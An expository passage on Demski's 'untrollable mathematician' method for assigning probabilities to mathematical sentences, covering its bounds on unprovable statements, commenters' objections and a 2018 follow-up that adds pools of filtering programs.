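The upper bound also applies to true universal statements. The probability of "PA is consistent" can never exceed 1 − μ("PA is inconsistent"), however many of C(0), C(1), C(2), … the announcer reads out. The same holds for every true universal statement that PA does not prove, so the weights keep the probabilities of these statements from reaching 0 or 1.

The protection is also uneven. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 1/100. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, points out that for any ε, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences could still swing between ε and 1 − ε. The probabilities converge, so the swings must eventually die down, but there may be a great many of them first. The commenter also objects that arithmetic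 contains infinite families of nearly identical sentences, and that it seems unnatural to protect a few members of a family much better than the rest.

Another comment calls the method "a bit cheaty". The reasoner assumes that the announcements are random draws from μ. After a thousand announcements of the form "A implies B", it still expects the next one to come from the same distribution, and it never learns that someone is selecting theorems to mislead it. The proofs of the bounds and convergence don't require the assumption to be true, so the method also works against a hostile announcer. But because the reasoner learns nothing about the source of its theorems, it will also miss useful patterns, such as that a source's statements always turn out to be provable.

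*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) tries to let the reasoner learn such patterns. It adds a pool of randomly chosen programs, each of which accepts or rejects sequences of sentences within a time limit. The reasoner discards any program that rejects the sequence of announcements so far, and uses the rest to decide which sentences may come next. It could then come to trust a source without first knowing everything the source will state. But a program may accept everything up to some point and then reject both A and not-A as the next sentence. The reasoner has to discard that program to continue, so it ends up expecting rules that have held for every theorem so far to fail eventually.
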